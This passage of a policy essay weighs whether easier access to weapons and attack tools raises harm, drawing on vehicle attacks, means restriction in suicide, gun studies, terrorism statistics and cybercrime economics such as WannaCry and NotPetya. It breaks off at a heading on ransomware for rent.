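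Calls for vehicle attacks had little effect by themselves. An al-Qaeda magazine urged its readers to use vehicles in 2010, and 55 months passed before the first attack that Jenkins and Butterworth could clearly label jihadist. The Islamic State's appeals in 2014 also brought little immediate response. In July 2016, a man drove a truck into a Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Of the 18 jihadist vehicle attacks between 2014 and September 2019, 15 came after Nice. The Islamic State published its own detailed article on the method four months after the Nice attack, so its propagandists may have been copying the attackers.

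The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) counts at least 99 terrorist vehicle attacks since 2006, with at least 270 people killed, and attributes much of the recent increase to the Islamic State's calls for attacks. The timing fits better with imitation of successful attacks than with a response to those calls. The range of attackers also fits better with imitation, since mentally disturbed people carried out more of the attacks than jihadists did. The calls may still have contributed, because the Islamic State had inspired the Nice driver and its earlier appeals could have prepared other people to follow him.

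Attackers may also have substituted cars for bombs because tighter security made bombs harder to use. Miller and Hayward (2019), in *I did my bit*, object that governments had been protecting likely targets for decades before vehicle attacks rose sharply. Jenkins and Butterworth reply that governments had also made explosives harder to get and conspiracies harder to form, and that Israel's West Bank barrier had made it difficult to smuggle bombs. Such measures would help explain why attackers turned to cars, but they took effect gradually, so they are less able to explain why the change happened so quickly.

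The drivers put little effort into their attacks. About 71 percent used their own or a family member's vehicle, and they killed fewer than two people per attack on average. Only 10 of the 184 attacks involved a rented vehicle alone, but these killed an average of 14 people. Even without the Nice attack, their average was at least three times that of attacks with the driver's own car. Renting takes little planning, yet very few attackers did it. This supports the objection that people who want to kill seldom look for the method that would kill the most. But the exceptions can do a lot of harm, as the Nice driver alone caused 86 of the 481 deaths in the database.

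### How attacks spread

In June 2017, Darren Osborne drove a rented van into worshippers near a mosque in north London, killing one. He called it revenge for the London Bridge attack sixteen days earlier, in which three men had driven a van into pedestrians. According to Miller and Hayward, he had no history of violent extremism or interest in it before he decided to attack. He could have rented a van years earlier, but news of other attacks seems to have given him a reason to kill and the idea of using a van.

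Miller and Hayward connect such cases to earlier research on imitation, including a 1971 study that linked notorious murders of the 1960s to later clusters of violent crime. Aircraft hijacking spread in a similar way. Jenkins and Butterworth count 28 hijackings worldwide in 1968, 84 in 1969 and 77 in 1970. None of the 225 hijackers in 1968 and 1969 died, whereas 21 of the 120 hijackers in 1972 did. The United States began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply.

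Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that vehicle attacks have spread more slowly than hijackings did because they are more dangerous for the attacker. About 27 percent of the attackers in their database died. That risk would deter someone who hoped to escape, but Israeli security officials believe that some Palestinian drivers wanted to die.

Jenkins and Butterworth also cite the clustering of attacks as evidence of imitation. In 2018, 26 of the 35 attacks fell into five clusters lasting 108 days in total, when an even spread would have put about ten in that time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they identified the clusters after seeing the dates, and random events also cluster. The rise after Nice and cases like Osborne's are more convincing.

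These counts show that the yearly chance of an attack by a given method can rise about twelvefold in a few years while the means stay the same. A calculation that treats this chance as fixed, as the simplest form of the argument from large numbers does, could therefore be badly wrong. We can't tell from the counts how many of the drivers would otherwise have used a knife or not attacked at all.

No comparable wave of imitations followed Aum's subway attack, although it was known worldwide. The attack took years and a lot of money to prepare, and it killed far fewer people than the Nice driver did with a rented truck. People seem to copy an attack when it succeeds and they can imagine doing the same. A tool that made a difficult weapon easy might therefore have little effect until someone used it successfully, and a large effect soon afterwards.

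### When warnings supply the idea

Defenders can also publicize a weapon by warning about it. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's ally and eventual successor, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons to al-Qaeda's military chief, Mohammed Atef. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled, and published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. He also advised Atef that finding a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way to proceed.

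Such warnings were common at the time. In November 1997 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to threaten a city.

The memo is good evidence that talk about access can influence what attackers try to get. In terms of the score, the warnings raised al-Qaeda's estimate of its chance of success. Attackers act on such estimates even when they are wrong, and this one was too optimistic, as the delays in al-Qaeda's anthrax project showed. But the warnings didn't create the wish to kill large numbers of people, since al-Qaeda's embassy bombings had killed more than 200 people eight months before al-Zawahiri wrote the memo. He was also trying to promote a project, and may have exaggerated how much his enemies feared it.

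Covid-19 did far more to show what biological weapons could do than anything Cohen said. The virus killed millions of people and shut down the world's richest economies. In April 2020 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the Security Council that the pandemic showed how a bioterrorist attack might unfold and could make one more likely.

Jihadists showed little sign of turning to biological weapons after Covid-19 began to spread. In March 2020 the Islamic State's newsletter advised followers to wash their hands and stay away from affected countries. In April Tunisian authorities said they had arrested two men over a plan to have infected people cough on members of the security forces, which needed no laboratory or skill. No jihadist programme comparable to al-Qaeda's anthrax project has come to light since.

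This counts against the idea that any vivid demonstration of a weapon's power will create demand for it. Covid also showed the drawbacks that Olvera's practitioners describe, because it killed people in Muslim countries as readily as in Western ones. Interest in biological weapons could have grown in secret, but al-Qaeda and the Islamic State usually try to reach as many potential recruits as they can, and an open campaign for biological attacks would have been hard to miss.

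The pandemic was a poor test of whether violent people would copy a biological attack. Nobody had claimed it as an attack, so they had no attacker to admire or copy, and no reason to think that someone like them could start another pandemic. If a person with no special training deliberately released a pathogen and killed thousands, that would be much more like the truck attack in Nice.

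## Evidence from guns, suicide methods and lone attackers

Vehicle attacks multiplied although access to cars hardly changed. To isolate the effect of access, researchers need the opposite case, where a deadly tool becomes scarcer or weaker while people's motives stay much the same. Suicide research has the best examples, because suicides are common enough to count every year and several countries have almost completely removed a widely used method.

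### Domestic gas in Britain

In the early 1960s British households cooked and heated with gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers then switched to gas with less carbon monoxide, and finally to natural gas, which has none. They did this to save money, so the timing did not depend on how many people were suicidal. In 1963 domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales, according to Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*. By 1975 it accounted for almost none, and the yearly number of suicides by all methods had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693.

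The annual number of gas suicides fell by nearly 2,300 and the annual total fell by about 2,000, so suicides by other methods offset only about an eighth of the drop. Suicides rose in most other European countries over the same period, so a general improvement in people's lives is unlikely to explain the drop. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have caused this. It also found that suicides by other methods rose markedly in some groups, so some people probably did switch.

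The same change had less consistent results in other countries. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries, including these four cases. The figures are yearly suicides per 100,000 people.

| Country and years | By gas | By other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962–1975 | 4.2 to 0.2 | 4.9 to 8.0 | 9.1 to 8.2 |
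| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | 1.4 to 0.04 | 5.2 to 8.6 | 6.6 to 8.6 |
| West Germany, 1963–1976 | 2.2 to 0.1 | 17.2 to 21.6 | 19.4 to 21.7 |
| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | 3.6 to 1.7 | 19.0 to 16.8 | 22.6 to 18.6 |

In the Netherlands, suicides by other methods rose by 3.4 per 100,000 while gas suicides fell by only 1.4, so switching can explain less than half of the rise, and something else was pushing Dutch suicides up. Scotland is a harder case for supporters of means restriction, because switching could account for up to three quarters of the fall in gas suicides there. Lim and colleagues conclude that restricting a poison works best when it is both lethal and common. Where few people use a method, removing it can't lower the total much, and other trends easily hide the effect.

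### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

In 1995 Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 per 100,000. Most of those who died had swallowed pesticides, which many small farmers keep at home. The government banned the most toxic products in stages. By 2005 the rate had fallen to 24, according to *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of how researchers influenced the country's policy.

In *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (2017), Knipe, Chang and colleagues studied Sri Lanka's phase-out of three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. They extended the 2001 to 2010 suicide trend in police records to 2015 and compared it with the actual deaths. Between 2011 and 2015 the pesticide suicide rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and the overall rate from 18.3 to 14.3. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than if the earlier trend had continued.

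The rate for other methods rose only slightly, from 9.9 to 10.1, but it had been falling before, so this was more than expected. The paper gives two figures for the excess in 2015, 394 deaths in a table and 645 in the text. The lower figure fits better with its separate estimate that suicides by all methods were 495 below trend. Using the lower figure, the excess offset about 40% of the drop in pesticide suicides relative to trend. Falling unemployment and better health care may have helped, but Knipe and colleagues doubt that either could have caused such a sudden drop.

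People also switched between pesticides. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* found that two insecticides caused 7 percent of pesticide suicides in rural areas in 2002–08 and 56 percent in 2011–16. Their share would have risen even if nobody had switched, because the banned products disappeared, but the halving of pesticide suicides would explain only a doubling, not an eightfold increase.

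*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives two reasons why total deaths fell even though people switched methods. A suicidal crisis is usually short, so someone who can't find the intended method may still be alive when it passes. And if the substitute is less lethal, more people survive the attempt. Even a small inconvenience can matter. After Britain limited the pack sizes of common painkillers in 1998, yearly suicides with one of them fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009, and Lim and colleagues found no rise in other methods.

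### Whether the weapon decides who dies

The same argument about substitution comes up with homicide. People who think gun laws are useless often say that a determined killer will find another weapon. The opposing claim, called the instrumentality effect, is that the weapon affects whether an assault kills, even when the attacker's intention is the same.

In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), the law professor Franklin Zimring used Chicago police records to compare how often knife and gun attacks killed. Between 1965 and 1967 the police recorded 16,518 serious knife attacks, of which 391 (2.4 percent) were fatal, and 6,360 gun attacks, of which 777 (12.2 percent) were fatal. Gun attacks were about five times as deadly. If the gun attackers had used knives, and their attacks had been only as deadly as the other knife attacks, about 80 percent of the people they killed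 would have lived.

Knife attackers don't seem to have been less serious than gun attackers, as they would be if people who really mean to kill chose guns. Zimring couldn't measure intent, but in a four-week sample, 70 percent of knife attacks and 56 percent of gun attacks caused a wound in a vital area such as the chest or head. He also found that 82 percent of the city's homicides in 1967 grew out of quarrels, and that in 54 percent of them the killer, the victim or both had been drinking, so most of these killers probably had no settled plan to cause a death.

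Comparing guns with other guns removes more of the difference between attackers. In The Regulatory Review's *Guns Do Kill People* (2018), Anthony Braga and Philip Cook describe their study of shootings in Boston between 2010 and 2014. They knew the gun's calibre (the width of its bullets) in 367 cases. Calibre was unrelated to the number of wounds, their location or the circumstances of the attack, much as if the guns had been assigned at random. Yet medium-calibre guns more than doubled the odds of death compared with small-calibre guns, and large-calibre guns raised them nearly fivefold. In a simulation that replaced all medium- and large-calibre guns with small-calibre ones, homicides fell by almost 40 percent.

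This is strong evidence against the idea that intention alone decides who dies. But it doesn't show how many attackers without guns would switch to another method, or which one. In a RAND survey, the median estimate among experts who favoured looser gun laws was that 90 percent of prevented gun homicides would happen anyway by other means. Among experts who favoured stricter laws, it was 20 percent, which is about what Zimring's figures imply if every gunman switched to a knife.

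Attackers might also switch to deadlier weapons. An essay on GunCite argues that rifle and shotgun wounds kill at least five times as often as handgun wounds, so a ban on handguns alone could increase deaths. On that figure, deaths would rise by about 60 percent if 30 percent of handgun attackers switched to long guns and the rest to knives. But 30 percent seems high, because a long gun is hard to carry unnoticed into a bar and most of the quarrels that Zimring studied began without preparation.

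### Australia's 1996 gun law

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned several types of gun and tightened the rules for owning others. The government bought back about 650,000 weapons. Researchers disagree about the effect of these measures, although they mostly use the same death statistics.

*Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* found that gun homicide and gun suicide rates fell at least twice as fast after the law as before it. *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (Baker and McPhedran, 2007) projected the earlier trends forward and found a clear effect only on gun suicide. A study reviewed in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* compared Australia with a weighted mixture of other countries and found that homicide fell but suicide did not change significantly. *The Australian firearms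 buyback and its effect on gun deaths* looked for sudden breaks in the data without assuming when they happened, and found no large effect on either.

Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996, so estimates of the law's effect depend on how much further they would have fallen without it. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) found that suicides without guns also declined, by 4.4 percent a year, so something besides the law probably contributed. Looking for a sudden break in the trend is also a poor way to test a law that took a year to carry out. Ramchand and Saunders reviewed this literature in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* and judged the evidence strongest for reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women.

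Australia had 13 mass shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before its 1996 gun law, and none in the ten and a half years after it. At the earlier rate, there would have been seven or eight in that later period. If the shootings were independent of one another, the chance of having none would be about one in 2,000. But they are probably not independent, because killers imitate one another, and a wave of shootings that ended by itself could produce similar figures.

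*A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* argues that the ban itself could have prevented only two of the 13 shootings. By its count, six could have been done with any gun, and five involved types that the law didn't ban. This count leaves out the effect of the new licensing rules, which may have kept legal types of gun away from some people who would have misused them. The paper also notes that Australia has had four more mass shootings since the studies it criticizes appeared.

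The worst attack since Port Arthur came in December 2025, when attackers killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They had obtained their guns legally, according to the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. Australians now own a record of more than four million registered guns, according to SBS's *Will new gun laws make Australians safer?* (2026), though the population has also grown by about half since 1996. In August 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that New South Wales would start another buyback on November 2, for owners who exceed a new limit of four guns, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). It will take years to learn whether this makes any difference, and an owner within the limit can still carry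 out a massacre.

### From impulsive acts to long plots

Much of this evidence concerns people who acted within hours of deciding to. A delay can outlast a suicidal crisis or a drunken quarrel, but people who plot for months have already persisted through many delays. Zimring excluded professional killers from his argument. He expected gangland assassins to get guns despite a ban, or to use something like dynamite if they couldn't. Aum Shinrikyo, which returned to its weapons after each failure, was much closer to these assassins than to people who kill in a drunken quarrel.

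If tools reduced such a plot to a few days' work, the findings on gas and guns would apply to it much more directly.

Instrumentality, the effect of a weapon's deadliness on how many people an attack kills, probably carries over to catastrophic weapons better than impulsiveness does, because it doesn't depend on the attacker changing his mind. A weapon that could kill thousands has no close substitute among guns, knives and cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten determined attackers each have a 2 percent chance of killing 5,000 people with a new weapon, for an expected total of 1,000 deaths. Denying them the weapon would prevent 900 of those expected deaths even if all ten instead carried out shootings that killed ten people each.

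The result reverses if the weapon is hard enough to use. If each of the ten had a 0.1 percent chance of success, together they would kill 50 people on average. Without access to the weapon, they would go back to guns and kill twice as many. Aum may have killed fewer people for this reason, since it spent years spraying harmless liquid when it could have used guns.

The gas studies also show how hard it would be to detect the benefit of restricting the means to carry out a pathogen attack. Making gas safe clearly reduced total suicides in England and Wales, where gas had accounted for 40 percent of them. Hardly anyone attempts mass murder with a pathogen, so a restriction could prevent a disaster without visibly changing the number of deaths for decades.

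### Whether individuals have become deadlier

Many people in the technology world were warning about guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking. Hanson doubted that the threat from small groups was growing, because he had yet to see anyone show a data series in which any of these let ever smaller groups do ever more damage.

He added two remarks in support. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had written in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had plotted an index of how many people different weapons could theoretically kill. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend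 in the damage that small actors do. A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. That is a fair criticism of counting in dollars, but it doesn't show that small actors are doing more damage over time.

The deadliest well-established attacks by one person allow a rough check. The deaths exclude the attacker.

| Method | Attack | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Arson | Subway train in Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 192 |
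| Aircraft | Germanwings Flight 9525, crashed by its co-pilot, 2015 | 149 |
| Vehicle | Truck in Nice, France, 2016 | 86 |
| Guns | Island of Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 69 |
| Knife | Care home in Sagamihara, Japan, 2016 | 19 |

The list depends partly on definitions. It omits the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, because Timothy McVeigh had help with the preparations. It also omits EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed in 1999 with 217 people on board. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief co-pilot's actions, but Egypt disputed this.

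All five attacks in the table happened after 2000, but earlier lone attackers also killed dozens of people. An arsonist killed 87 people at a New York social club in 1990, and a South Korean policeman killed more than 50 with guns and grenades in 1982. In 1875 a man who wanted to sink a ship for the insurance money killed about 80 people in the port of Bremerhaven when his bomb went off too early. The world's population has doubled since the mid-1970s, and the highest death toll tends to rise with more people and more years even if nothing else changes. Kelly overstated his case, since a lone attacker in 1818 had no airliner to crash, but the worst lone attacks have killed tens of people or a few hundred for well over a century.

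The death tolls in the table also don't rise with the sophistication of the weapon. Fire is the oldest method listed and killed the most people. Much of the difference came from the target and from luck. In Daegu, most of the victims died on a second train that pulled into the burning station. Nearly everyone can start a fire, so the rarity of such attacks is some evidence that motive is the limit.

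Hanson's complaint therefore holds up for the tools that individuals have had so far, but it is weaker as a forecast. Deaths depend on defences as well as weapons, so better trauma care or fire-resistant trains could have hidden an increase in attackers' power. More importantly, the need for Sandberg's support teams may have kept the worst weapons out of individuals' hands, and we can't tell from the past record what would happen if a lone attacker no longer needed such a team.

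Data on terrorism, which mostly concern groups, don't show attacks becoming deadlier either. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard count 180 deadly attacks worldwide in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, an increase due largely to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8 percent. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* likewise found that mass homicides, and the rate of deaths from them, gradually declined between 1974 and 2020.

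### Heavy tails and quiet decades

Most of these figures describe ordinary attacks, but the danger comes from extreme ones. The sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, meaning that very large attacks are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve, as human height roughly does. Some attacks kill a thousand times as many people as the average attack.

Clauset and Woodard's main model is a power law, which they fitted to attacks that killed at least ten people. The probability of an attack with x deaths is proportional to:

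x^(−2.4)

In the model, the probability that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−1.4, so attacks at least ten times as large are about 25 times as rare (10^1.4). The September 11 attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, by the count used in the analysis. Under the model, an attack that kills at least ten people has about a one in 2,600 chance of reaching that size, and a deadly attack of any size has about a one in 37,000 chance. There were 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, so the expected number at least that large is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 30 percent.

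They removed September 11 from the data before fitting the curve, so that the event wouldn't raise its own estimated probability. To allow for the small number of large attacks, they drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining data, fitted the model to each and averaged the results. They then tried two curves whose tails thin out faster, which gave estimates of 19 and 11 percent. All three curves fit the observed attacks about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Their estimates differ more for still larger attacks.

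Because of this uncertainty, a short period without extreme attacks is weak evidence about how likely they are. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021, if terrorists continued to carry out about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. None happened, but even on their highest estimate that was slightly more likely than not. For an attack ten times as large, the power law implies about one every 2,800 years at the average rate of attacks from 1968 to 2007. The probability of seeing none in forty years would then be almost 99 percent, so their absence would hardly help us tell whether attacks that size are impossible or just very rare.

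The model assumes that attack sizes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Paddock notes in an editorial on the paper (*Editorial*, 2013) that other statisticians questioned the independence assumption. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), one of the published responses, also warned against predicting rare events from past history alone. Imitation among attackers is one reason to share these doubts. Clauset and Woodard accept that technology and politics change over time, and defend the model's assumption only for the whole world over several decades.

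The second assumption is the bigger problem for catastrophic misuse, because the data consist almost entirely of attacks with guns, bombs and fire. Clauset and Woodard found that unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than conventional ones, but that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size. A curve fitted to bombings therefore can't give the odds of a million deaths from a pathogen, and a new weapon could make the past distribution irrelevant. The model does show that a long run of small attacks doesn't prove that large ones can't happen.

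### The Rees and Pinker bet

Rees and Pinker tried to test fears of biological terror or error by betting on whether it would cause a million casualties by a deadline. Covid-19 easily passed that threshold. Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The only open question was whether the virus had come from a laboratory or from an animal outside one.

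Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explains that he and Rees had set no detailed rules for deciding their bet because neither had expected the cause to be so ambiguous. They quickly agreed that a laboratory origin would mean Rees had won, and that the early scientific consensus for an animal origin wasn't convincing enough to settle the bet. The rule they finally adopted came from the forecasting site Metaculus and required two of 11 public health agencies to favour a laboratory origin.

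Ridley, who thinks the virus probably escaped from a laboratory, objected that this rule favoured Pinker whatever the truth was. When he went through the list in December 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and most of the others had taken no position, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker replied that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, while a scientist should keep weighing all the evidence. By then he himself put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60 percent, and Rees also thought a leak more likely than not, which would have made Rees the winner.

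Many specialists disagree with them. Twenty-three former members of a World Health Organization advisory group wrote in 2026 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin for COVID, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. They added that certainty would require more data.

Even if the cause had been clear, the bet would have been a weak test of Rees's fears. Pinker accepted it in 2017, which left less than four years for the event to begin. If biological terror or error caused a million casualties once every 50 years on average, Pinker would have had a more than 92 percent chance of winning.

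## Hacking before AI agents: widespread tools, limited catastrophe

The bet between Rees and Pinker covered one kind of rare disaster over a few years. Computer crime is a better test of what happens when offensive capability spreads, because there are many attackers and they attack constantly. Copying an attack program costs nothing, criminals have traded such programs for decades, and hackers can work from countries whose police won't arrest them. Some cyberattacks have caused billions of dollars of damage, but none has killed thousands of people.

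### Why most careless users escape harm

Most internet users are unharmed each year, including many who ignore basic precautions. This conflicts with what security engineers often assume, which is that an attacker will find the weakest point in any defence, so one bad password is enough to ruin its owner. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain why so many users escape harm.

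Widespread hacking tools have done limited damage partly because users far outnumber attackers. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even two million criminals preying on two billion users would have a thousand users each. Nobody can study that many people closely, so most criminals use a single method on many people at once. Whether the method is profitable depends on the precautions of everyone they attack, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-effort defence. Careful users partly protect careless ones by making the method less profitable.

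To stay in business, a criminal needs attacks that pay on average:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain per attack, including failures. C is the cost per attack, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. An attack that would work on thousands of people can still lose money, in which case criminals have no reason to use it. Florêncio and Herley's example is a bank password based on the name of the owner's dog. Knowing the name might open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than it brought in.

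Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100 has such a password, researching each user by hand costs $1, and one stolen password in 50 yields $1,000 before the bank notices. The table compares this attack with a version in which software researches each user for one cent, and with a mass email that tricks one user in 1,000 into revealing a password.

| | Dog's name, by hand | Mass email | Dog's name, by software |
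|---|---|---|---|
| Users attacked | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Passwords obtained | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accounts that yield money | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Income | $200,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit | −$800,000 | $19,000 | $190,000 |

Two hundred accounts are worth robbing, but the attacker can't tell in advance which ones, and finding them costs more than he can steal. The email is much less effective but makes money. Guessing passwords from dogs' names becomes profitable only when research costs less than 20 cents a person. If that cost fell from $1 to 25 cents, the attack would still be unprofitable, but a further fall to 15 cents would put 200 people at risk who had been safe for years with the same bad passwords.

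Herley calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs very little more. Spam is scalable, and so is a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. Such attacks reach nearly everyone, but they are easy to notice, so they attract defenders and competitors. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that most users never experience most attacks because targeted attackers reach far fewer people and must therefore find unusually valuable ones.

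Finding those people is hard. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts has to find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. By comparison, in the figures Herley cites, mammograms are positive only about 14 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it.

Banks and email providers also protect careless users, so the attackers' finances are only part of the explanation. But the argument accounts well for the many known weaknesses that hardly anyone exploits. Criminals could do far more damage than they do, but they refrain because it wouldn't pay. Motive limits them in this sense, but it depends heavily on cost, so a cheaper tool can still lead to a lot of harm.

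A tool does little to increase harm unless it helps with the step that limits attackers. Herley argued that thieves already had more stolen bank passwords than they could use. The passwords sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so the thieves needed "money mules", people who would accept a transfer and send the money on in a form the bank couldn't recover. Each mule could be used for only one or two transfers. While mules were scarce, giving thieves free passwords would hardly have increased theft.

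### What happens when attack methods become public

Someone who discovers a flaw in a program can announce it to everyone at once, or tell the maker first so that it can prepare a fix. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra compared the results of the two policies using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, they write in LSE Business Review. The alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the research.

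*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that immediate disclosure made attacks start earlier, raised a firm's risk of a first attack on any given day and spread attacks to more firms. The total number of attacks was about the same with or without immediate disclosure, because immediate disclosure also made attacks stop sooner. An earlier paper from the same project, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found that immediate disclosure slightly increased the share of systems attacked and slightly reduced the volume of attacks. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders also acted sooner, and that attackers moved on once a flaw stopped being useful.

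This is only limited evidence that spreading knowledge does little harm, because both policies end with the flaw becoming public. It compares earlier release with later release, not release with secrecy. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarizes research by Bilge and Dumitras that comes closer to comparing release with secrecy. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The increase is so large partly because the few attackers who know a secret flaw have reason to use it sparingly, but it also shows that many others were ready to use the flaw once they knew of it.

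Knowing about a flaw is also different from having an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of it. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) used data from nearly 500 organizations and found that attacks began 98 days earlier on average when someone released exploit code before the patch. Defenders took longer to fix these flaws, 63 days on average against 53 for others. If Ransbotham and Mitra are also right, public warnings help defenders catch up, but releasing exploit code mainly helps attackers.

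Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with published exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much activity as those without. Some of that difference must arise because people write exploits for the most widely used software, which criminals would attack anyway. Cyentia also reports that, of the flaws published since 2017, 6.5 percent had public exploit code, attackers exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20 percent of the flaws with public code and under 3 percent of the rest. No attacks were detected on the other 80 percent of flaws with public code, as we would expect from the economics of mass attacks.

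Price matters too. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian criminal market and compared the exploits on sale there with Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. As a rule of thumb, when an exploit's price doubled, the odds that attackers used it on a large scale halved. But exploits also get cheaper with age, so price isn't the only difference between them. Renting a kit that handled every step of an attack cost about $700 for three weeks on average. Half the exploits in these kits were more than nine months old when they reached the market, so customers were evidently content with old flaws that many people still hadn't fixed.

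These markets are less open than they may seem. After Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the market expelled inactive users, and Allodi spent more than six months building a reputation in related forums before it readmitted him. According to *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits*, sellers also struggle to prove that an exploit works without revealing it, and buyers risk paying for nothing.

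### EternalBlue and damage nobody planned

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many computers didn't have it. On May 12 a worm named WannaCry began spreading through EternalBlue, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded around $300 in bitcoin to restore them. The worm disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. A British researcher halted the main outbreak on its first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading.

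Estimates of the damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The ransom payments came to less than $200,000. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

WannaCry is an unusually clean test of what a tool adds. Symantec found that the same attackers had used an almost identical version between February and April, in a small number of attacks that hardly anyone noticed. The only important difference from the May version was how the program spread, because the earlier one lacked EternalBlue. The attackers' aims presumably didn't change between April and May, so their means must have been the limit on how much harm they did.

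EternalBlue also shows how much an exploit's effects depend on who uses it. Before the North Koreans used it to spread WannaCry, other criminals who wanted to go unnoticed had used it to install Adylkuzz, a program that generated cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Adylkuzz closed the flaw after infecting a computer to keep rivals out, which probably prevented some WannaCry infections.

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid a program called NotPetya in an update to accounting software that most Ukrainian companies used. The program displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because it permanently destroyed data. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with another leaked exploit and a tool for stealing passwords, so it could also spread to computers with Microsoft's patch. That makes EternalBlue's contribution harder to isolate than in WannaCry. NotPetya spread worldwide through companies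 with offices in Ukraine and crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, which makes NotPetya the most expensive cyberattack on record by most accounts.

Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and its officers almost certainly did not mean to hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company, which was among the victims. It is less clear whether they minded hurting Western firms that did business in Ukraine. The first famous worm also spread out of control. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it in 1988 and meant it to spread quietly. It copied itself far too often and disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

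The number of people who want a catastrophe is a poor guide to the risk from such weapons. Morris didn't want one. But nobody has shown that either of the 2017 worms killed anyone, and both attackers were governments that could have developed their own exploits, so the leak saved them work but didn't give amateurs the capabilities of a military power.

### Ransomware for rent

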